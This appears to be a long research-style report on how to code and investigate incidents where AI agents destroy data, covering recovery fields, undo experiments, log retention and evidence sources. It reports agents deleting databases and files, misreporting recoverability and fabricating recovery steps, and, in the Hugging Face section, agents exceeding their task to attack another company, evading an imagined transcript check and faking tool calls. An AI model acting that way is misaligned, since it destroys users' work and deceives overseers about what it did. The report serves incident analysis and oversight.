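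Even a complete account of the aftermath can show only that an action was reversible, not that it was irreversible. If someone restored the data, it was restorable, but if nobody did, restoring it may have been impossible or the owner may have believed an agent that wrongly said it was. The coder would need evidence about the backups and deadlines, or at least a documented attempt that failed, before entering "irreversible".

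### What tools declare about themselves

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to agents. Servers can attach hints to each tool, so it might seem that a coder could look up reversibility there. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four hints in a blog post, each with a default value for tools that leave it out:

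- Read-only: the tool changes nothing (default: false).
- Destructive: the tool may destroy something (default: true).
- Idempotent: repeating the call has no further effect (default: false).
- Open-world: the tool deals with things outside a closed system (default: true).

None of these hints covers whether anyone can undo the effect. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes a non-destructive tool as one that makes only additive updates. By that definition, publishing a secret is non-destructive, and moving a file to the recycle bin could count as destructive. The hints may also be wrong, so under the protocol, agent software should not trust them unless they come from a trusted server.

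Waghmare and Sufi drafted class labels for 536 tools on 20 servers and compared them with the hints for the 481 tools where comparison was possible. They translated the hints into classes by assigning R0 to read-only tools, R4 to any other open-world tools, R3 to the remaining destructive tools, and R1 to the rest.

The hints and the labels differed for 118 of the 481 tools, or about a quarter. The hints gave the higher class for 85 tools and the lower class for 33. If an agent had to ask before any action in R2 or above, relying on the hints instead of the labels would have added an approval step for 41 tools and removed it for 20.

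Most of the agreement came from tools that only read things:

| Draft label | Tools compared | Same class from the hints |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 303 | 280 |
| R1, restorable | 28 | 7 |
| R2, compensable | 13 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 3 |
| R4, irreversible | 98 | 73 |

For the three middle classes, where recovery is possible but may take money or help, the hints matched the labels for only 10 of 80 tools. Some of the mismatches come from how the hints were translated into classes rather than from the hints themselves. No combination of hints translates to R2, the compensable class, so none of its 13 tools could match. The translation also assigns R4 to every open-world tool that can change something, which accounts for 32 of the 36 mismatches in R3.

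The labels are no more reliable as a standard, because nobody has validated them independently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance, and Sufi, the only human reviewer, mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. The 118 differences are therefore not necessarily errors in the hints. For example, ten of the tools had a read-only hint and an R4 label, and someone would have to examine what each tool does to tell whether the hint or the label is wrong.

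## How can a record describe recovery, and do undo methods work?

In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, buildersitch reports that Claude Code lost a project's files and their Git history. The harness keeps a log of what the agent reads, writes and runs. The developer spent a few hours guiding an agent through a recovery and got most of the files back in full, but not the history. The developer later recovered the history too, by extracting the git commands from the log and replaying them in order.

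The log existed from the beginning, so most of the loss was always reversible, whatever the developer believed on the first day. The amount recovered grew over time, from nothing to most of the files and then the history too. If the developer had never thought of the log, the files would have stayed lost even though their loss was reversible. A record can show this only if it has separate fields for reversibility and recovery.

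### The recovery fields

Seven fields cover most of what a reader would want to know:

- Method: version history, backup, provider's help, rebuilding from other records, compensation, none tried, or unknown, with a note on whether it worked
- People: who started the recovery, and whose tool or staff carried it out
- Times: when the agent acted, when someone noticed, when the recovery began, and when it ended
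- Share recovered: a number in the same unit as the amount affected
- Remaining loss: what nobody got back
- Agent's statement: the agent's words about recoverability, and whether they proved true
- Date of the entry

The methods overlap, so a coder should be able to enter more than one. The PocketOS recovery, for example, counts as both "backup" and "provider's help".

Unlike the other methods, rebuilding can introduce mistakes. PocketOS's customers had no original to compare their rebuilt bookings with. A coder shouldn't count rebuilt data as restored unless someone has checked it.

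A single recovery time can be misleading. For PocketOS, it could be the 30 minutes Railway spent on the work or the about two days customers waited. If the record gives all four times, readers can calculate either.

The agent's statement about recovery needs its own field because it may be false, as in the Replit case, and users may act on it. Among the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, one agent told its user that recovery would depend on whatever backups the user had, while another made up recovery steps. Users can lose data if they wrongly believe that recovery is impossible, or waste time on steps that cannot work.

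Readers can tell from an entry's date how much the coder could have known. "Three months of data lost" was a fair entry for PocketOS on 25 April 2026 but was wrong three days later. Coders should add a new dated entry rather than overwrite the old one, because the sequence also shows how long the owner believed the data was gone.

### July 2026: a database that came back in part

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) concerns a developer who was trying out Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on a personal website. The developer had given the agent access to Supabase, the database hosting service that held the site's live data. The entry dates the incident to 28 July.

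The agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a program that manages structural changes. To plan a change, Prisma can use a scratch copy called a shadow database. Madden's post for Prisma, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), explains that the program wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma normally creates this database itself, but many hosting services don't allow that, so the user has to supply an address, and the agent supplied the address of the live database.

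Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 records about tools, 21 configurations for its comparison pages, and its users, reviews and likes. Prisma then began rebuilding the database structure from outdated instructions that didn't include the tables for blog posts and API keys, so those two tables disappeared altogether.

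The recovery method is fairly clear. Antipov writes that backups only partly helped, and that the developer also used data that had survived elsewhere. The site still needed an unplanned rebuild. The coder should therefore enter both "backup" and "rebuilding from other records".

The share recovered is much less clear. According to the AI Incident Database, "most content was later recovered or rebuilt". Antipov writes that most of the information *could* be restored, which describes reversibility rather than recovery. Neither gives a count, though the 130 tool records and 21 configurations would be easy to count, and the developer could probably have retyped many of them. The users and reviews came from other people, and neither account makes clear whether they were restored. Readers would care most about those losses, so it would be better to give them their own row, with recovery marked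 "unknown", than to let "most" cover everything.

In the opening lines of a first-hand Reddit post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the developer complains that the agent wiped the entire database within ten minutes. Someone coding the incident from those lines alone would have recorded no recovery. Madden's post supports the account of how the wipe happened, since Prisma has no obvious reason to exaggerate a danger in its own product, although the post also promotes a new version without shadow databases. It provides no evidence about the recovery.

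Even the incident's date needs checking, because one report linked from the AI Incident Database places it in early August, but Antipov and Madden had both written about it by 30 July.

### September 2026: 48,218 files

In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. The developer has since removed the post, so TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the loss of the files as alleged.

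As TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells it, the developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. The agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. For the eleventh, the agent had to replace an old test copy that contained 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows folder but points to a folder elsewhere, and these pointed to the live files.

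Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent wrote its own script to delete the test copy. The script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, but it didn't catch junctions, a similar kind of pointer. In 103 seconds, the script deleted 55,550 files, including 48,218 that did not belong to the test copy. The agent then told the developer, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

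The script also deleted the file contents and history stored in the project's Git repository, which was on the same computer. The index, Git's list of the files it tracks, survived with 7,221 paths, but it can't be used to recover the files' contents.

A copy on GitHub would have saved at most 7,221 of the 48,218 files, or about 15%, if the index listed everything that Git was tracking. Many commenters told the developer that such a copy would have prevented the loss, but the other 41,000 or so files would have needed an ordinary backup. The tracked files may have been the most valuable ones, because developers usually track their code and often leave out large data files.

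Some commenters suggested file recovery software or Shadow Copy, a Windows feature that can keep earlier versions of files. TechRadar does not report whether the developer tried either, so both the recovery and the reversibility should be recorded as "unknown". The record should not say "irreversible" just because Git could not restore the files and the developer seemed to have no other copy. The agent's own log might have been another way to recover files, as it was for buildersitch, though presumably only files that the agent had read or written.

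Everything in this record depends on one person's account. The numbers in the post are consistent, but that doesn't show that the post was true. The record should mark the whole case as alleged and note that the original post is gone, so that readers don't mistake several news articles for independent accounts.

### October 2026: a season of television

In October, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the finished edit of a new season of TV4's Swedish reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* had disappeared. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the show's production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost and that several hundred people would have to help redo it.

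TV4 confirmed the loss but not the cause. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first blamed a technical fault and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that the case did not involve an AI agent acting on its own and that most production companies now use AI. Later that day, TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff responsible, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

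News outlets interpreted these statements differently. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes Lindqvist as flatly denying that an agent was responsible, while Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* writes that she did not rule out AI entirely. "The human factor" could also describe an employee who gave an agent the wrong folder. The coder should record the agent's involvement only as "alleged by unnamed sources, denied by the broadcaster". Mastiff's staff are best placed to know what happened, but the company has not given its own account.

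The recovery is easier to code, because TV4 is open about it. The backup failed, but the raw footage survived, and the production team has to edit the season again from the beginning. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November 2026 to an unspecified date in 2027. The recovery method is "rebuilding from other records", and none of the finished edit has been recovered. The raw footage should not count toward the share recovered, because it was never lost. Counting it would show a large recovery even though the editors lost all their work.

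An entry of "backup failed" also needs a note giving the reason. The backup may never have run, the action that caused the damage may also have deleted it, or it may be unreadable. Keeping copies elsewhere is the remedy for deletion by the same action, which happened at PocketOS. Test restores would be a better remedy for unreadable backups. TV4 has not said publicly which of these happened at Mastiff.

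Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that snapshots, version histories or forensic recovery might still restore some of the edit. A company would be unlikely to redo hundreds of days of work if it knew of an easier way, so the edit is probably gone, but "unknown" is still the safer value to record for reversibility.

| Field | July database | September files | October edit |
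|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's involvement | Reported by the developer | Alleged in a deleted post | Alleged by unnamed sources; denied by TV4 |
| Amount affected | 22 tables | 48,218 files and the Git history | One season's finished edit |
| Method | Backup; rebuilding from other records | Unknown | Backup failed; rebuilding from raw footage |
| People | Developer | Unknown | Production team |
| End of recovery | Unknown | Unknown | Not finished; premiere due in 2027 |
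| Share recovered | "Most"; no count | Unknown | None of the edit |
| Remaining loss | Unknown, perhaps users and reviews | Unknown | The edit; several hundred days of work |
| Agent's statement on recoverability | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Reversibility | Restorable in part | Unknown | Unknown |
| Date of latest account used | 30 July, apart from the undated database entry | Late September | October |

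The September case has the most precise account of the agent's action but almost nothing on recovery. In the October case, the recovery is well documented but the agent is disputed. A single "confirmed" or "alleged" label for each incident would hide these differences, so each field should have its own label.

### What an undo can destroy

An undo that works immediately after a mistake may cause harm an hour later, because somebody may have used the file or database in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small files and databases made for the test.

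In the file experiment, test software saved a copy of a text file before an agent's tool edited it. In some trials, the file changed again before the undo. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The simplest restores the whole saved copy. The second does so only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and is meant to remove only the agent's changes.

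They ran each combination on four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings. All four versions gave the same result each time:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit erased | No undo; later edit kept | Agent's edit removed; later edit kept |
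| Someone edits the same line | Later edit erased | No undo; later edit kept | No undo; later edit kept |

In a fourth scenario, the software could not save a copy before the agent's edit, so it withheld the edit. This scenario brought the total to 48 observations.

Restoring the whole copy erased the later edit in all eight trials that included one. These trials still passed the usual test of a restoration, which is whether the file matches its original state. The merge did best, but it had to leave the agent's mistake in place when both edits affected the same line. A person then has to decide what the line should contain.

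Waghmare and Sufi also ran six tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program. They tested 16 scenarios with two texts each, which gave 32 observations, and repeating the whole test produced the same outcomes. In an ordinary case, Git's "soft reset" undid the agent's commit perfectly by moving the branch back one commit and leaving the files unchanged.

The soft reset worked less well when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge. While someone is merging two lines of work, Git keeps a few small files that record which commit is being merged in and how. In both trials, the soft reset restored the branch, the staged changes and the working files, but not these merge files. The user's next commit could then look like an ordinary commit, with no link to the branch being merged in. All the text would still be there, so the user might not notice for a long time.

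Another Git failure occurred when a colleague had added a commit after the agent's. In both trials, an instruction to go back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. Checking that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this mistake, but the agent's commit was still not undone.

In the database experiment, the agent created a table and the undo deleted it. If someone had added a row in between, the undo deleted that row too. The database then matched its original state, because neither the table nor the row had existed at the start. For a changed row, Waghmare and Sufi used a safer undo that put the old value back only if the row still contained the agent's value. It restored the row even when other rows had changed since, and did nothing when someone had changed the same row after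 the agent did.

These experiments cannot show how often undo methods fail in practice. Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to test particular claims, and two versions of a text are hardly independent samples. The later edits also came one at a time, but in a busy system somebody may be writing while the undo is running. Still, one reliable failure is enough to show that somebody can lose something even when the original state is restored.

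An incident record therefore needs an eighth recovery field, for damage done by the recovery itself. The coder would enter what the recovery removed, how much, and whose work it was. Replit's rollback is a candidate because it discards everything that happened after the checkpoint. PocketOS may be another. Its customers had been entering bookings into a three-month-old backup when Railway restored the deleted data, so someone presumably had to combine the two versions or discard one.

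The default value should be "unknown". To enter "none", a coder needs to know what the data looked like both before the agent's mistake and just before the recovery. Few people save a copy of a broken database before they repair it, but a copy would make the field much easier to fill in and let them undo a bad recovery.

The method field also needs to identify the software. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsent text and tried to recover it. In the versions they tested, reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered unsaved text from a rich text editor, which allows formatting. Another user would learn very little from an entry such as "reopened the tab" unless it also named the browser and the type of editor.

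### Letting the agent undo its own mistakes

People can only undo mistakes they have noticed. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, to help agents notice mistakes sooner. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files, so it can record every change to a file, whichever command caused it.

YoloFS holds an agent's changes in a staging area, so the original files don't change until the user commits. It also takes snapshots as the agent works. After running a command, the agent can see which files the command affected. If a routine build has deleted a folder, for example, the agent can return to the snapshot from before the build and try something else.

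Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it left the side effects alone because they looked like part of what the user wanted, but they were still in the staging area, where the user could reject them.

Eleven tasks are too few for a reliable success rate, and Zhong and colleagues designed both the tasks and the filesystem. Still, the three misses suggest that a list of changed files helps an agent that has caused damage by accident, but not one that has misunderstood the request, because that agent's changes match its plan. The staging area protects against a misunderstanding only if the user reads the list before committing the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed fewer responses from the user with it, which may leave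 users more patience for the final review.

In the September case, the agent noticed its mistake only after the files were gone. With a staging area, the script would have deleted nothing permanently, and the developer could have rejected the change. But YoloFS runs on Linux, and the developer was using Windows. Even on Linux, it would not have helped with the July database, because Supabase kept the data on its own servers and the agent reached it over the network.

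Staging also affects how a coder should fill in the action fields. If a user rejects a staged deletion, the files were never deleted, so the status is "stopped" and the recovery fields stay empty. If the user commits the deletion and restores the files from a backup the next day, the status is "completed" and the recovery fields describe the restoration. Without this rule, a harness with good staging would appear to have made many deletions followed by successful recoveries.

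### Memory, workflow and outside effects

A report that somebody "rolled back the agent" can refer to different things. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Such an agent may store a user's preferences, lessons from past tasks, and a list of open tasks and commitments. It will also have changed things outside itself, such as by making a purchase. Ding and colleagues treat these outside effects as separate from the agent's memory, but argue that people must be able to trace them to the stored information that led to them.

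Suppose an agent remembers a customer's old address and sends three parcels there. Three kinds of rollback are possible:

- Memory: someone deletes the old address, so the fourth parcel goes to the right place. The first three are still at the wrong one.
- Workflow: someone returns the task to the point before the agent ordered the deliveries. The agent can now do that step again.
- Outside effects: someone recalls the parcels or sends replacements. If the old address is still in the agent's memory, the replacements may go there too.

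Rolling back only the workflow can make matters worse. If the task returns to a point before a payment, the agent's notes no longer show the payment, and the agent may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what the agent retries after someone restores it to an earlier checkpoint.

Rolling back memory is also harder than deleting one entry. The agent may have used the old address in a summary of the customer's account, and that summary remains after someone deletes the original entry. Ding and colleagues therefore define recoverability to include the stored item, information derived from it, and the decisions it affected.

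One review coded 435 works and found that research concentrates on how agents accumulate and retrieve information, with less on how to govern, recover or give it up. It calls rollback "the rarest capability" in the life cycle of stored information. The review maps a chosen area of research but isn't exhaustive, and it doesn't measure what commercial products can do. Still, it suggests that people coding incidents will often find that files or data were rolled back but nobody tried to correct what the agent remembers.

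A coder can record each kind of rollback in its own row. For the parcels, the record might show the memory as corrected, the workflow as untouched and the outside effect as compensated by three replacement deliveries. If a news report mentions only that a company "restored the agent to an earlier state", the entry for outside effects should be "unknown", because restoring the agent doesn't reverse those effects.

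## What evidence is there for filling in these fields?

The best source for a field is usually the record closest to what the field describes. A card statement is better evidence of the amount charged than the agent's summary, and the user's original message is better evidence of authorisation than a company's later account. Few coders can choose their sources, though, because they learn of most incidents from a news article or a social media post.

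### What each source can support

Press reports usually name the agent, what it damaged and roughly how much. They often leave out credentials and approval settings, and they describe the recovery only up to the day of publication.

A user's posts are the best public source for what they asked the agent to do and when they noticed the damage. But users may not know what their tokens allow, or that a provider has another backup. Company statements can fill those gaps, as Railway's did for PocketOS. A company also chooses what to leave out, as Amazon did when it described only Kiro's default approval setting.

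Three other kinds of evidence are rarely public. An agent transcript contains the messages, the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the model's reasoning. A harness log can add approval prompts, the answers to them, times and errors. An access record is a log kept by the service the agent acted on, such as a hosting provider's list of requests with the account and token used for each one.

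A transcript shows which commands the agent issued, but not changes missing from their output. Gemini CLI's transcript, for example, would have contained a series of move commands that appeared to work. The access record is better evidence of what the commands did, but if the agent used a developer's account, it may not show whether the agent or the developer acted. Someone filling in the fields who has both records can match their entries by time.

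| Source | Fields it can support | Fields it usually cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Press report | Object, approximate amount, outcome so far | Credential scope, approval, exact command |
| User's posts | Request, instructions, time noticed, recovery attempts | Full scope of a token, provider's backups |
| Company statement | Credential scope, separation, provider's part in the recovery | User's exact instructions |
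| Agent transcript | Request, plan, commands, agent's statements | Effects outside the session, reversibility |
| Harness log | Approval, times, errors | Authorisation, effects on other systems |
| Access record | Account, token, object, time, effect | Authorisation, intended result |

### What reports should contain and what developers should keep

Ezell and colleagues set out the evidence that an investigator needs to explain an agent incident:

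- Activity logs: everything that went into and came out of the model and the harness, including prompts, web pages, reasoning and actions, with times
- System documentation: the exact version of the system, its settings and a log of recent changes
- Tool information: what each tool can do, what access it requires, and what happened when the agent used it

They divide this evidence between the incident report and material that developers should retain and give to investigators on request. For tools, the division looks like this:

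| Subject | Incident report | Retained by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What the tool enables the agent to do | What the agent did or attempted |
| Access | Whether the tool requires a login, key or billing details | How the agent gained access |
| State | Not listed | The tool's state before, during and after, such as the contents of a shopping basket |
| Problems | Not listed | Errors and their causes |

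Whether the coded fields can be filled in depends mostly on what material was kept. A report on Operator's egg purchase could meet the reporting requirements for tools by stating that the browser could place orders and that Instacart required a login. It would not have to include whose login the agent used or what was in the basket before checkout.

OpenAI could have recorded the basket because, as Ezell and colleagues note, Operator uses its own browser rather than the user's. When a coding agent runs on a user's laptop, the user may be the only one who knows the permissions, settings and installed software. The developer can ask for these details, as other software makers do after a crash, but the user doesn't have to provide them.

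Ezell and colleagues give four examples of how an agent gains access: credentials from the user, credentials from the developer, an account that the agent created, and tools with no access requirements. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, which fits none of these, so the list also needs "found by the agent".

Developers have little incentive to publish what they keep. They might be more willing to fill in coded fields from their complete logs, because a value such as "found by the agent" reveals much less than a transcript. Outsiders couldn't check the value, so the record should attribute it to the developer.

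### Memory, delegation and identity

If an attacker plants a false bank account number in an agent's memory in March, and the agent pays an invoice to that account in June, the June log would show that the agent read the number, but not where it came from. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want a record of everything the agent reads from memory and writes to it. A version number is enough for data the agent can't change, but the log needs a full copy of data the agent can change, because the original may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

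Besides the identity behind each tool call, they ask for the messages between agents and the full chain of delegation, back to the person or agent that started the task. These records help fill in the authorisation field, because an instruction from another agent counts as authorisation only if a person entitled to decide had allowed that agent to give it.

Even detailed logs can be hard to read. When agents run on several computers, the clocks may disagree, and a coder may not be able to put the actions in order. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest translating low-level events, such as a browser agent's clicks, into meaningful ones, but they call how to do this an open research problem.

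### What an agent's confession can prove

A transcript is good evidence that an agent wrote certain words, which is all that the field for the agent's statement requires. It doesn't establish that the statement is true, and some claims in it may be true while others are false. For example, the PocketOS agent confessed that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A complete tool log could confirm that the agent didn't check, because checking would have required a tool call, but no log could confirm that it had guessed.

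An agent asked to explain itself produces text that fits the conversation so far, including any accusation the user has made. Reasoning that it wrote before acting is better evidence because it predates any accusation. Ezell and colleagues mention an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. But they cite research showing that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that led to an action, and that models penalised for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide it.

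A coder can often classify a mistake without knowing the reason for it. Ezell and colleagues distinguish failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, and treat all four as visible flaws in behaviour, not as claims about a mind. For example, a coder can see in the transcript that Gemini CLI carried on after a command had failed, regardless of what the agent wrote later. Two coders might still classify this mistake differently, because overlooking information counts as a failure of observation, while not responding to feedback from a tool counts as a failure of execution.

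Confessions are even less useful for the reversibility field, because whether an action can be reversed depends on backups, deadlines and outside help that the agent may know nothing about. The Replit agent, for example, made a false claim about rollback.

### What the logs added in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit security flaws in software.

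Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company discovered the intrusion through AI-assisted detection. Hugging Face could see what the attacker had done, but Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the attacker only as an AI agent framework and doesn't identify who ran it. OpenAI was also investigating. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) explains that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already stopped working. Neither company's records had been enough to connect the attack to its source.

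Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion, presented as an inference, that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have regarded this as cheating.

OpenAI then gave three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research access to its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

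| Subject | Earlier public accounts | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents involved | "An agent", or two AI systems | About 1,200 exchanged messages; about 700 joined the attack |
| Time of the actions | 9 to 13 July | Attack from 11 July, after earlier preparation |
| Intended result | Stealing test solutions | Mainly learning how the automated scorer worked |
| Awareness of limits | Perhaps none | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task |
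| Delegation | None reported | Agents gave one another assignments |

In July, OpenAI attributed the attack to two of its AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR's evidence also points to two models, but the number of models doesn't show how many agents were running on them. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* explains that the August reports added details about how hundreds of agents communicated and divided up the work. The reported dates probably differ because Hugging Face's reconstruction includes preparatory steps, so a codebook should define when an action begins.

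Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the agents' aim because they could read the agents' messages and reasoning. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers they needed, so stealing solutions would have helped them little. But the agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answers, and they were looking for a way around that check.

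As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never used such a check. The agents' reasoning was therefore good evidence of what they were trying to do, but not of how the test worked. A coder who relied on it to describe the safeguards would have recorded a control that did not exist.

The instructions also help fill in the authorisation field. They limited each agent to one specified vulnerability in its target, which supports the value "forbidden" for an attack on another company. Assignments from other agents don't change that. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent, but no person had authorised that agent to order an attack.

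#### What the logs could not settle

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run, but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the command shown was not the one that ran. The agents faked these calls to get past a check they had imagined, whereas Pustozerova and colleagues warn that agents may manipulate logs if somebody has programmed or compromised them to do so. Every fake that Wijk and colleagues found was small and obvious, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently ambitious one might leave no trace in the transcript. An access record from the affected service is therefore worth checking even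 when the transcript looks complete.

The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. It made errors that they missed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it suggested that a malicious change to Hugging Face's code might be less concerning because other agents had approved it. The Indian Express reports that Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". A coder who uses a model to read transcripts should check the authorisation values it assigns against the user's instructions.

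The Record reports that Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to examine the attack commands, but the models' safety filters blocked it, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers.

OpenAI set the dates of METR's investigation and could redact non-public information. The agreed questions did not cover the extent of the security breach, so the report is a poor source for the object and amount fields. According to The Record, OpenAI's initial public statement also omitted what data was accessed and how long the agent had access. A coder would therefore have to rely mainly on Hugging Face for those fields. The Decoder reports that METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including how training led to the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

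Researchers without a developer's help have even less evidence. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public wikis by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The posts are good evidence of what the agents wrote, including the answers they shared to a web research task, but the researchers note that the agents' unpublished reasoning would probably reveal much more about their motives.

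### How long the evidence lasts

Some of those wiki posts no longer exist. One wiki saved only edits longer than 64 characters and another only those longer than 100, so the researchers could not recover every deleted page. Repairs can destroy evidence too. On 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI replaced an internal system that agents had been misusing to communicate. According to OpenAI, the replacement erased all the messages the agents had left there.

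Developers also delete logs to save storage and protect users' privacy. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers could also get agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic stored nothing by default, unless the law required it. These policies can change, so a coder should look up the one in force at the time of the incident.

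Keeping logs for thirty days is enough for a deleted production database, which somebody will probably notice within hours. It would not have been enough for the oversized Azure database, because the developer received the bill six months after the agent created the database. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They suggest longer default periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can make purchases from a user's account.

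Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires logging throughout a high-risk system's lifetime and retention of the logs for at least six months. High-risk systems include AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring (Annex III), and AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I). Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. An ordinary coding agent working on a small company's database probably falls under neither annex.

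Even where the minimum applies, the Act doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Six months may also be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually and nobody notices until later.

Keeping transcripts longer creates risks, because they can contain passwords, customer records and private messages. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish what a log should preserve from what a report should disclose. They warn that someone might attack a company to force confidential information into a mandatory report. Companies also limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others.

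When a coder enters "unknown", the record should give the reason, such as "never logged", "deleted" or "not published". Cursor's approval setting at PocketOS is "not published", so it could still be filled in if Crane released it. The messages that OpenAI erased on 6 July are "deleted", so asking OpenAI for them again probably wouldn't help.

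## What have studies found by coding many agent mishaps?

Researchers who want to compare hundreds of mishaps rarely have access to logs, so they mostly rely on what users post. Two collections, one of reports about agents misusing files and one of complaints about coding tools, cover many of the fields for actions and recovery.

### 290 reports of file misuse

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were GitHub issues (205), and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a US government list of security flaws. A third of the reports were about Claude Code (97). Codex accounted for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28 and eight other harnesses for 35.

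They sorted the reports into three groups:

- Incidents (158): the report confirmed harm.
- Exploits (49): someone demonstrated a way to attack the agent.
- Weaknesses (83): the report described a flaw without showing any impact.

They coded the impact of the 207 incidents and exploits in five fields. They first labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. Many reports leave something out, so the percentages exclude unknown values. An earlier version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues gives the number of known cases behind each field:

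| Field | Known cases | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 207 | Write 44%; delete 39%; leak 17% |
| Scope of the harm | 205 | Project only 58%; system files 15%; user's other files 14%; secrets 13% |
| Agent's reaction | 152 | Carried on unaware 68%; apologised 21%; lied 11% |
| User's awareness | 201 | Noticed at once 83%; noticed later 10%; never noticed 8% |
| Recovery | 180 | Easy 31%; took substantial effort 29%; partial loss 17%; total loss 23% |

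Agents damaged files slightly more often by writing to them than by deleting them, although the best-known incidents, such as Replit and PocketOS, are deletions. The harmful writes typically replaced working code with placeholders or emptied a file. A harness that asked for approval only before deletions would miss these writes, which are the largest group.

Deletions can also start with a copy that looks harmless. In one report, an agent copied files from iCloud, Apple's storage service, and then deleted the originals. The copies were empty placeholders, so the user lost 110 legal documents.

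The awareness figures are weak evidence of how often damage goes unseen, because users can't report what they haven't noticed. The cases in which the user never noticed (8%, or about 16 cases) were reported by security researchers, who were typically describing silent theft of credentials. YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, a summary on the project's website, labels this group "designed-invisible", which describes the attack rather than the user.

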